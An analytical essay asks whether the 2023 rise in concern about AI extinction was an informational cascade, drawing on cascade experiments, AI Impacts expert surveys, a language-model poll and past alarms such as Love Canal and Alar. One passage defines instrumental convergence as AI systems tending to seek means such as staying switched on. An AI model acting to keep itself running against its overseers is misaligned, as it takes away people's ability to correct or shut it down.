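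Laboratory results may not carry over to experts. Rich and Liu describe a comparison in which professional traders refused to start a cascade 51 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for students. The traders earned about as much as the students and avoided more of the cascades that led to the wrong answer. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's expectation that well-informed people are harder to sway. But the traders knew that a ball would indicate the right answer two times in three, and no AI researcher had a comparable figure for how reliable their impressions of GPT-4 were.

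The experiments are also a poor guide to why people copy. *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory* (Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein, 2005) repeated the test with 227 people and found that fewer than a tenth could make the deductions the model requires. Many participants who appear to be in a rational cascade may just like to agree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) makes the same point about research communities, where a taste for conformity can produce almost the same behaviour as a rational cascade.

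Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants what they believed as well as what they chose, to help distinguish those who would have followed the crowd whatever their signal from those whose signal happened to agree with it.

Rewards also affect how often cascades form. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated Anderson and Holt's experiment and added a version that paid people for agreeing with the group. According to Rich and Liu, cascades occurred about 78 percent of the time when people were paid for being right and about 97 percent when they were paid for conforming. Junior staff at the AI companies may have been closer to the second situation after their chief executives signed.

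### The people who don't follow

The philosopher Patricia Rich thinks economists have been too quick to call people irrational for sticking to their own signals. Rich and Liu simulated 400,000 rounds of the urn game with ten players. Carol is right 74 percent of the time if she follows the evidence as a whole, and 67 percent of the time if she reports her own ball. But when she reports her own ball, the last two players each improve from 79 to 82 percent, and the fifth to eighth players gain about two points each. The others' total gain is about fourteen points, roughly twice what Carol loses.

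Rich and Liu compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. Reporting one's own signal is the cooperative move. Players can do better this way in the long run if the same people play repeatedly and take turns going early, because each will usually be one of the players who benefit.

*Rationalizing Independent Thinking in Information Cascades* (Rich, 2020) describes simulations in which players faced many cascade problems and changed their strategy according to how well they had done. Players who never joined a cascade flourished, and sometimes the conformists disappeared completely, although conformists typically had higher average payoffs. Rich explained this with principles from population biology. Conformists depend on the information that non-conformists reveal, which puts them at a hidden disadvantage. The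 PhilPeople abstract of the finished paper, *Hidden Costs of Epistemic Conformity* (2025), describes the people who don't conform in experiments as "a robust, substantial minority".

Her simulations show that it can be reasonable to resist a crowd, but not that resisters are more likely to be right on any particular occasion. Carol is less accurate when she goes with her own ball. So critics of the 2023 surge may have helped everyone by saying what they privately thought, whether or not they were correct. The same is true of Yudkowsky and others who warned about AI when hardly anyone agreed with them.

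A group can also get this benefit by design. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes using the first few people as "guinea pigs", who must act on their own signals before anyone can copy others. In the hut, the first ten hikers would each write on a separate slip of paper, and the logbook would stay locked away until all ten had done so.

### How far to discount

In the model, someone who was impressed by the number of signers should greatly lower their credence if they get evidence that the surge was a cascade. The woman who reached 75 percent by counting ten warnings separately should go back to about 8 to 13 percent, or to whatever the first signer's evidence supports if that signer was an expert.

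The cascade doesn't justify going below the 5 percent she started with, because none of the hikers' entries has a likelihood ratio below 1. To argue that the surge was evidence of safety, a critic would have to show that alarm spreads more easily about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. Critics are right that a herd with poor evidence is wrong more than a third of the time, but a hiker who ignored the logbook and trusted her own strip would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

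The outsider would learn much more from a few private answers than from more signatures. Suppose she could question ten hikers who had never seen the logbook, and seven of them reported that their strips showed "unsafe". The three who disagreed would cancel out three of the seven, leaving four strips' worth of evidence, or a likelihood ratio of about 5. Her credence that the water is unsafe would rise from 5 to about 21 percent.

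## What AI researchers believed before and after the surge

In the summer of 2022, 738 AI researchers privately filled in a questionnaire that asked, among much else, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. ChatGPT was not yet public and nobody had written the pause letter, so the events of 2023 can't have caused their answers. These answers are the closest we have to opinions formed independently of the surge. The same team put the same questions to similar people in October 2023, so we can see how far private opinion moved while public opinion was changing fast.

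### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016, each time emailing researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compared them with 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio covered the results in detail.

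Two of the questions matter most here. For the outcomes question, the team told respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the extinction question, which made no such assumption, they estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

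| Round | Researchers invited | Responses (response rate) | Median for "extremely bad" outcomes | Median for extinction or disempowerment | Year with even odds of machines beating people at every task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 5% | Not asked | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 (17%) | 5% | 5% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 5% | 2047 |
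| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed (10%) | – | 10% | 2042 |

The wording of the extinction question didn't change from 2022 to 2024, so those three medians are comparable. The 5 percent figure from 2016 comes from the outcomes question, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

The surge came between the second and third rounds, and neither median moved. On the outcomes question, the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. Grace's team invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, because researchers from the original two conferences answered much like the rest.

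Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which AI researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of beating people at every task moved one year earlier. By October 2023, it had moved another thirteen years earlier. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority also rose, from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, so most of that change happened before ChatGPT.

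### Other opinions from before ChatGPT

Other teams also surveyed researchers in those years and got less alarming results. In 2019, 524 people who had published at the same two conferences answered a version of the outcomes question. Grace and colleagues report that these respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 percent.

In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Agreeing takes less than believing in extinction, since a nuclear war might leave survivors and respondents only had to find the catastrophe plausible. Yet most disagreed, at about the time when most AI Impacts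 respondents were giving extinction-level outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Some people may not call a 5 percent chance plausible. The samples also differed, and only about one in twenty of the people in the Metasurvey's target population took part.

The most elaborate exercise of that year was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. A little over half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-range forecasting. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then compared their reasons in teams from their own group, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts, so everyone had a reason to look for arguments that would persuade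 the other group.

Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. Nuclear and biological specialists gave 2 percent, and the fifteen general experts on existential risk gave 4.75 percent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the survey's 5 percent, because the tournament set a deadline and didn't count disempowerment.

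After four months of argument, neither side had changed the other's views much. Goldman's first test for choosing between experts is how well they answer each other's arguments, and a novice watching the tournament would have seen no winner. She could have looked at track records instead, which favoured the superforecasters, though both groups went on to underestimate AI progress on the questions that have since resolved.

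This stubbornness is evidence against the idea that informed people easily adopt one another's credences. But the test is imperfect, because the participants faced a divided group, whereas people in a cascade see a long run of others making the same choice.

### Did the worry grow, or only the talk?

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement and just before the Bletchley summit, the typical AI researcher's credence in extinction from AI was the same as in 2022. If that belief had spread through the research community as a cascade, the questionnaires from that month should have shown a rise. So the surge was a rise in attention that, at least among researchers, didn't come with a rise in credence.

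The typical researcher doesn't seem to have concluded from the chatbots that AI was more dangerous, either. Researchers did conclude that very capable AI was closer, but the extinction question doesn't capture that change well because it has no deadline. A researcher who believed such machines had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and who moved their expected arrival from 2060 to 2047, could have had good reason to talk about the risk much more in 2023 without changing her answer.

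That explanation doesn't account for what the newspapers covered. In the 2023 round, 86 percent of respondents thought that AI making false information easy to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. The priorities of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were closer to the typical researcher's than those on the front pages.

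These numbers better fit Hendrycks's account of the extinction statement as a "coming-out", because the anonymous answers show plenty of worry before 2023 and little change afterwards. In 2022, almost half of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, though few of them were saying anything similar in public.

Researchers' private estimates of the risk would also have stayed flat if the alarm were only a fashion. But those who signed only to please others should have had private estimates too low to justify signing, and 5 percent is high enough. The questionnaires were anonymous, however, so nobody can match them to the signatures, and the signers may have been more or less worried than their colleagues.

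These people may have concealed their opinions, or nobody may have asked for them. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Many of the rest may have come up with their number while filling in the form, in which case they would have had no earlier opinion to conceal.

Some evidence suggests that a worried researcher might have had reason to keep quiet. In 2022, 59 percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research, so anyone who raised the subject could expect some colleagues to put it down to ignorance. But the figure was still 55 percent in October 2023, so if that attitude had kept people silent, it had hardly changed by the time they spoke.

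In the Metasurvey, respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Some guesses were far off, and respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve the field's practical problems. That mistake was about scaling rather than catastrophe, but it shows that researchers could misread opinion in their own field in 2022, and preference falsification persists only when people make this kind of mistake.

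So hidden concern is a reasonable account of some researchers. For the typical respondent, "unexamined" is probably a better word than "hidden".

The unchanged median could also be misleading, because people answer such questions with round numbers. Suppose 100 researchers answer, 53 of them say 5 percent or less, and 47 say 10 percent or more. The median is 5. If four of the first group change their answer from 5 to 10, the median doubles, although the other 96 answers are the same. If instead 20 people had gone from 1 percent to 5, the median would have stayed at 5.

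Something similar happened within the 2023 round. Grace's team gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. In the general version, 47 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, and the median was 5 percent. In another version, which asked about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, and the median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable. The four-point gap could easily be chance, and the rounding made it look like a doubling.

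The same caution applies to the rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent between October 2023 and December 2024. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10 percent across all three versions of the question. Pooling the three versions from 2023 gives between 46 and 47 percent. If the later round used the same versions in similar proportions, the doubled median reflects a rise of about five percentage points in the share giving at least 10 percent. The mean for the general version rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Researchers were somewhat more worried in December 2024 than a year before, but far from twice as worried.

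But rounding doesn't support the idea that researchers became more alarmed during the surge itself, because answers to the outcomes question shifted downwards even though the median stayed the same. The 2022 extinction question is less informative, because only 149 people answered the general version, too few to detect a shift of a few points in either direction.

### How far to trust the answers

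These surveys are often criticized because most recipients don't reply. In 2023, AI Impacts counted 2,778 respondents out of 18,459 working addresses, or about 15%. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate the level of concern, by an amount we can calculate with simple arithmetic.

Of the researchers who responded, 47 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. If they were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share in the whole group would be about 31 percent. If all the researchers who didn't respond thought the risk was below 10 percent, it would be about 7 percent. The second case is implausible, but response rates alone can't rule it out.

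Grace and colleagues reply that they paid participants and gave few hints of the survey's content in the invitation. They found similar response rates across most of the groups of researchers they compared. A response rate around 15 percent is normal for a mailing of that size. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter noted that the largest differences they knew of, such as those between academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1. With a difference that large, a reported 40 percent might really be 30 or 50, which seems a fair guess at the uncertainty.

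Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the figures from any one round, because a bias that stays constant cancels out. But the bias may have changed after the spring of 2023, when AI risk was in the news and worried researchers may have become more eager to give their views. That would have raised the October figures, yet on the outcomes question they fell.

According to Portfolio, the 2024 team also thought that the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its names. Researchers there may see things differently. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI could set off explosive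 growth. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half in a recent series of video interviews, as SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). The producers found their interviewees through their own contacts and admitted that the group wasn't representative, so his answer is weak evidence of what company researchers in general believe.

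Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a great deal. In the 2023 round, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability expected even odds of machines beating people at every task in 17 years. Those asked to give a probability for a given year expected even odds in 34 years. The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how the organisers asked. The estimates were also much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

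Grace answers part of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. The survey used four wordings across all respondents, and the 2023 median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the fourth. This also partly answers Dietterich's objection, since the extinction question doesn't assume that machines will outperform people, yet its mean was higher than that of the outcomes question, 16.2 percent against 9 percent.

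But her reply shows only that the answers are stable when the questions are similar. All four wordings asked for a percentage without giving examples of small probabilities, the feature that mattered so much for the college graduates. Grace and her colleagues accept that the same effect might apply to researchers, although quantitative training may protect them. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. Still, the same pool of people gave an average of 9 percent on one question and 16 percent on another, which is a reason to doubt both numbers.

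Many respondents may never have encountered the arguments over whether AI could cause human extinction. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

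The link between reading more and worrying more is only a correlation, as is Grace and her colleagues' similar finding about people who had thought hard about AI risk. Reading may make researchers worry, but worry also makes people read. The lawyer who spent her summer on the arguments because a headline had frightened her would appear in either survey as a well-informed, concerned respondent. An experiment would help if a random half of the researchers read the best arguments on both sides before estimating the risk. The tournament came close to that, and its participants mostly kept their original estimates.

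**Earlier influence.** The 2022 answers could still reflect alarm that predates the surge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell's warning came two years before the first survey in 2016, so even its respondents could have been repeating what they had heard from others. No round of the survey was conducted before famous people had raised the alarm.

Researchers' answers in 2023 look less like copying than one might fear. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the responses to the general extinction question and found that the middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent. If researchers had picked up a number from each other, their answers ought to be closer together. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 56 percent of respondents thought they disagreed moderately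 or a lot with the typical researcher about the timing of advanced AI, so that majority wasn't simply reporting what it took to be the consensus.

The disagreement weakens the evidence, since answers this different can't all be near the truth. Estimates from researchers who rarely think about the question are probably weak private signals, perhaps as weak as a test strip that is right 60 percent of the time. A couple of thousand weak signals can still be good evidence if they are independent enough.

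### How many opinions is 241 opinions?

In November 2026, Julian Kauk put the general extinction question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers to the same question varied about five times as much.

The agreement among these answers is not impressive, even though 10 percent was also the researchers' median in December 2024. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, much of it shared between models, including news stories about earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey. The explanations in 18 percent of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

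Statisticians have a formula for what dependence costs. Suppose n sources are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. Averaging them gives the same accuracy as averaging this many independent sources:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The 241 models count as about two independent sources if their correlation ρ is 0.5, and about 1.1 if it is 0.9. Nobody has measured ρ for questions like this one, but it must be high for systems that learned from the same text and gave such similar answers. Adding models barely helps, because they can never count as more than 1/ρ independent sources.

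Newer models don't give higher estimates than older ones, but they agree with each other more. Their answers had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, against 5.5 for models released before March 2026. Kauk's explanation is that newer models share more training data or go through similar training afterwards, so their agreement need not mean that they are getting closer to the right answer. He also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, about 13 percent at the top of the price range and 7 percent at the bottom. He suggests that better systems may have some insight into what they can do, but says that his data don't show it.

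The formula applies to people too. The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023 had read many of the same papers and used the same chatbots. A sample that large measures quite precisely what researchers think. But if their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their answers would measure the danger only about as well as the independent opinions of ten thoughtful people, which may not be very well on a question with no track record.

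## How earlier alarms that spread this way turned out

If alarms that spread as cascades had nearly always been false, the way concern about AI spread in 2023 would be evidence against it. James Lewis relied on that assumption when he listed failed predictions, and we can check it against the historical record.

Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 paper on availability cascades describes several such alarms, including those over Love Canal and Alar. They present both under the heading "Costly availability errors", but they don't claim that most cascades are errors. They wrote that campaigns to start cascades "often produce social benefits" by getting people to discuss problems that have festered for years, though such campaigns sometimes do great harm. They added that a reader who thought one of these alarms was justified would be disputing an example, not the theory. In a footnote, they admitted that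 vivid examples persuade readers through the same mental shortcut they were describing.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar, and a school and houses were soon built. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and in 1978 the local newspaper printed frightening stories about residents' health. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised her neighbours and urged them to report every possible symptom, even a couple of extra pimples. That August the state's health commissioner and then President Carter declared emergencies, and the state agreed to move 239 families.

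The alarm over Love Canal kept growing after scientists began to say it was overblown. In 1980 the press got hold of a study, done without a control group, that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. The New York Times put it on the front page before other scientists had reviewed it. An expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this made little difference. In May residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year to clean up toxic waste sites, and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994.

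Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They cited a report on unfounded health scares for their claim that follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends. The report came from the American Council on Science and Health, an organisation that has argued that many such fears are groundless.

Better evidence came later. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) traced 6,181 people whom the state had interviewed between 1978 and 1982 and found that 725 had died by the end of 1996. Their death rate was 1.04 times that of New York State outside New York City, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range that fits the data) of 0.96 to 1.12. The death rate from heart attacks was 39 percent above the state's but not above the surrounding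 county's, which suggests a regional difference. The death rate from injuries, including accidents and suicides, was 41 percent above the state's. The researchers couldn't rule out that the chemicals' effects on the nervous system, or psychological stress, contributed to these deaths. If stress did, some of it may have come from the alarm and the evacuation.

Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, found 304 cancers among 5,052 former residents, 5 percent fewer than expected from the state's rates. Bladder cancer was 44 percent more common than expected and kidney cancer 48 percent, but the numbers were small enough that chance could explain both. Other studies have linked these two cancers to chemicals like those in the canal, so we can't dismiss the increases.

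The follow-up therefore does not support the fear of an epidemic of death and cancer. The contamination did occur, though. Investigators took more than 800 air samples from 400 homes and found the highest levels of two industrial chemicals in the homes nearest the landfill.

Both sides have claimed that the state's research on Love Canal supports them. Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* said it vindicated the sceptics, because former residents weren't especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration* (Scott, 2008) reported that the state's preliminary findings showed higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer. Gibbs thought even this research was incomplete and called it a "final whitewash". Much of the disagreement is about whether to look at the totals or at particular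 illnesses.

The research also had limits that make it a poor test of the original alarm. It used existing registries, and the health department acknowledged that the research might not link an unusual pattern to the chemicals (Sun Journal, 2004). The cancer study left out diagnoses before 1979, and half the people in it were 30 or younger when they entered. Officials had also moved the families nearest the canal in 1978, so the study can show how people fared after leaving, but not how another twenty years in those houses would have affected them.

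### Alar

Apple growers used Alar to keep fruit on the tree for longer. Alar contains a small amount of UDMH, which causes tumours in mice. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer. The television programme 60 Minutes reported the estimate in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and one worried caller asked whether apple juice should go to a toxic waste dump rather than down the kitchen sink.

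The Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate of the cancer risk from Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, implies about 240 cancers per million exposed children. The Environmental Protection Agency first put the risk at one in 111,000, or about 9 cancers per million, and later at one in 250,000, or 4 per million. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. By then, Washington State's apple industry had lost at least $125 million in six months.

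The EPA also wanted Alar off the market, though those who call Alar a false scare emphasise these numbers. In May 1989, the agency said that lifetime exposure might pose an unreasonable risk and that it would go ahead with a ban it had already planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*. It also said that the short-term risk was not significant and did not justify emergency action. That November, the EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced that Uniroyal, the manufacturer, had itself asked to cancel all food uses. Later studies had mixed results, but the EPA went on classifying Alar as a probable human carcinogen, according to EBSCO. California still lists it as a carcinogen in OEHHA's *Daminozide*, an entry in the state's database of chemical hazards.

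NRDC's *All About Alar* emphasises that apple growers sued over the broadcast and lost because they couldn't prove it false. But their loss doesn't show that the broadcast was accurate.

The Alar alarm was partly right. American regulators agreed that Alar was probably a carcinogen and that growers should stop using it. But the NRDC's estimate of the cancer risk was about 60 times the EPA's eventual one, and parents had no good reason to throw away apple juice.

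An experiment reported in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) may help to explain such a large gap. When a cancer risk from arsenic in their water was described vividly, people would pay the same amount to remove it even if it was ten times as large. If people respond to a frightening description and ignore the probability, a cascade about a real hazard can still produce far too much fear.

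### How many alarms were false?

Two cases are too few to show what usually happens, so Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for more. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from four publications. They checked each claim against reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national ones, and then against journal articles if neither existed.

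A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not what the government had suspected. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list their verdict on every case. The totals are:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
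| Real risk | 28 | Love Canal |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without government action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Alar |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only 4 of the 88 cases that critics had cited as overreactions, about 5 percent, were genuine false alarms. The critics' examples included acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. The low share of false alarms is strong evidence against citing a list of past panics without checking its entries.

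But the 5 percent figure is too low for our purpose, because it counts mistaken regulations, not mistaken beliefs. In 1998 a study of 12 children led many British parents to fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates fell in the meantime. This was a clear false alarm, but Hansen and colleagues left it out of the four because no government had restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms without government action were false, and so were all 32 uncertain ones, the total would rise to 47 of 88, or 53 percent. Both assumptions are surely too strong, but they show how much the rate depends on how a false alarm is defined.

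The "real risk" category is also broad, because a case could qualify if people were exposed to a hazard, even if no one had shown that they were harmed. Love Canal can therefore be listed as a real risk here even though Kuran and Sunstein consider it unproven. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective, and publish their verdicts so that others can repeat the exercise.

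Kuran and Sunstein thought that governments had spent too much on minor risks, not that every risk was imaginary. Their other examples include the outcries over Agent Orange and asbestos in schools, both of which are "real risks" in the table. The two judgments are compatible, because a risk can be real and still not deserve the money spent on it.

### Warnings that people ignored

Hansen and Tickner's chapter belongs to *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency project about hazards that people were warned of early but failed to act on. All the case studies in its first volume, published in 2001, were of this kind. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest cases where precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

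Asbestos is one of the best-known hazards of this kind. British factory inspectors reported harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999, and asbestos killed many thousands of people in the meantime. Anyone in 1930 who concluded from the lack of alarm that asbestos was safe would have been badly wrong. Asbestos also appears twice among the 88 supposed overreactions, once for schools and once for hair dryers, so it can be an example of both public panic and official neglect.

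Hansen and Tickner suggest some reasons why dangers are neglected. An agency that acknowledges a danger has to act on it, and affected industries may accuse it of creating hysteria. Hansen and Tickner also describe companies that recruited respected scientists to cast doubt on evidence of harm. Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs can therefore work to spread alarm or to suppress it, and a list of false alarms may be part of a campaign.

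### Swine flu and the year 2000

Most of these alarms were about a harm that people thought was already happening, such as cancer from apples. The 2023 surge was about a future event, as were two earlier alarms that prompted large and expensive preparations.

In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Experts who met President Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the American population. One government adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee hardly discussed the idea.

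About 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because reports linked the vaccine to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count this as one of the four genuine false alarms, but they doubt that the decision to vaccinate was unreasonable given what scientists knew at the time. The fear was therefore probably justified, even though it turned out to be wrong.

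The year 2000 computer problem is much harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers worried that on 1 January 2000 computers would read the date as 1900, disrupting banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing software. There were scattered faults that day but no disaster.

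After the Y2K new year passed quietly, some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. The quiet day is weak evidence for either view. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of happening if the danger was serious and engineers had worked hard on it, and a 99 percent chance if the danger had always been small. The likelihood ratio in favour of a small danger would then be only 1.1.

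Some countries, including Italy, started preparing for the Y2K bug late and spent far less than others, but they also had few serious failures. This is evidence that at least some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. It isn't conclusive, because those countries may have depended less on old custom-built software, and they could install fixes that suppliers had already written for other customers.

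Swine flu is easier to judge because the United States can be compared with countries that vaccinated nobody. The virus didn't reappear in those countries or anywhere else the following winter, so the American vaccinations can't be what prevented an epidemic.

### Why there is no simple base rate

Suppose someone who has read about all these cases wants to know how often an alarm that spreads as a cascade is right. She would need to count four kinds of case:

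| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alarm spread** | Justified public concern | Panics |
| **No alarm spread** | Ignored hazards | Everything that rightly worried nobody |

People who write about panics collect alarms that proved false, while the first volume of *Late Lessons* collected hazards whose early warnings were neglected. Both chose their cases after the outcomes were known, or thought to be known, so neither collection can show how often alarms turn out to be right.

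The top-left cell is the easiest to overlook, because people don't usually remember a correct alarm as an alarm once the concern becomes ordinary knowledge, as it did with smoking. The bottom-right cell has too many cases to count. Working out the likelihood ratio for an alarm requires some idea of all four numbers.

A fair test would need a list of alarms compiled before their outcomes were known, and a record of how each one spread. Hansen and colleagues didn't sort their 88 cases by how the alarm spread, so even if all their verdicts were correct, they wouldn't show whether cascades do worse than alarms that spread in other ways.

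This record is even harder to apply to extinction from AI. Researchers corrected the Alar estimate by measuring how much of the chemical people ate and what it did to animals, and they tested the fears about Love Canal by counting deaths. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count. Hansen and Tickner found few parallels even among their four genuine false alarms, and concluded that each risk is unique.

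The lesson that transfers best to AI is that a hazard can be real while the widely repeated estimate of it is far too high. Someone who knows only the headlines therefore has a reason to expect exaggeration, but can't tell from them how much. The NRDC's estimate of the risk from Alar was 60 times the EPA's. That doesn't justify dividing the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent by 60 to get about 0.08 percent, because the factor came from evidence about apples and the researchers' estimate was already 5 percent in 2022, before the surge began.

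## What overshoot would mean and which evidence would show it

Regulators could tell that the fear of Alar had gone too far because they had a better estimate of the cancer risk to compare it with. Nobody has a better estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so it isn't obvious what people mean when they say the 2023 surge went too far, or not far enough. "Too far" could mean that people talked about extinction too much, that they thought it too probable, or that governments and companies did too much about it.

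### Three quantities and two standards

Suppose an engineer films a crack in the dam above a small town and the video spreads. The local paper covers little else for a month, and residents tell a pollster that the dam has a 30 percent chance of failing within ten years. The best-informed engineers put the chance at 2 percent. A failure would do £100 million of damage, so at 2 percent the expected loss is £2 million. A £300,000 repair would remove nearly all of that expected loss, but the council only puts up warning signs.

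The residents' credence is fifteen times too high, yet the council has done too little, so someone who says the town overreacted and someone who says it ignored the danger could both be right. It is harder to say whether the newspaper gave the dam too much attention, because a probability doesn't determine how many pages a crack deserves. The answer depends partly on what the newspaper left out. A month of dam stories did no harm if they replaced the horoscope, but may have done harm if they replaced reports about a junction where several people die each year.

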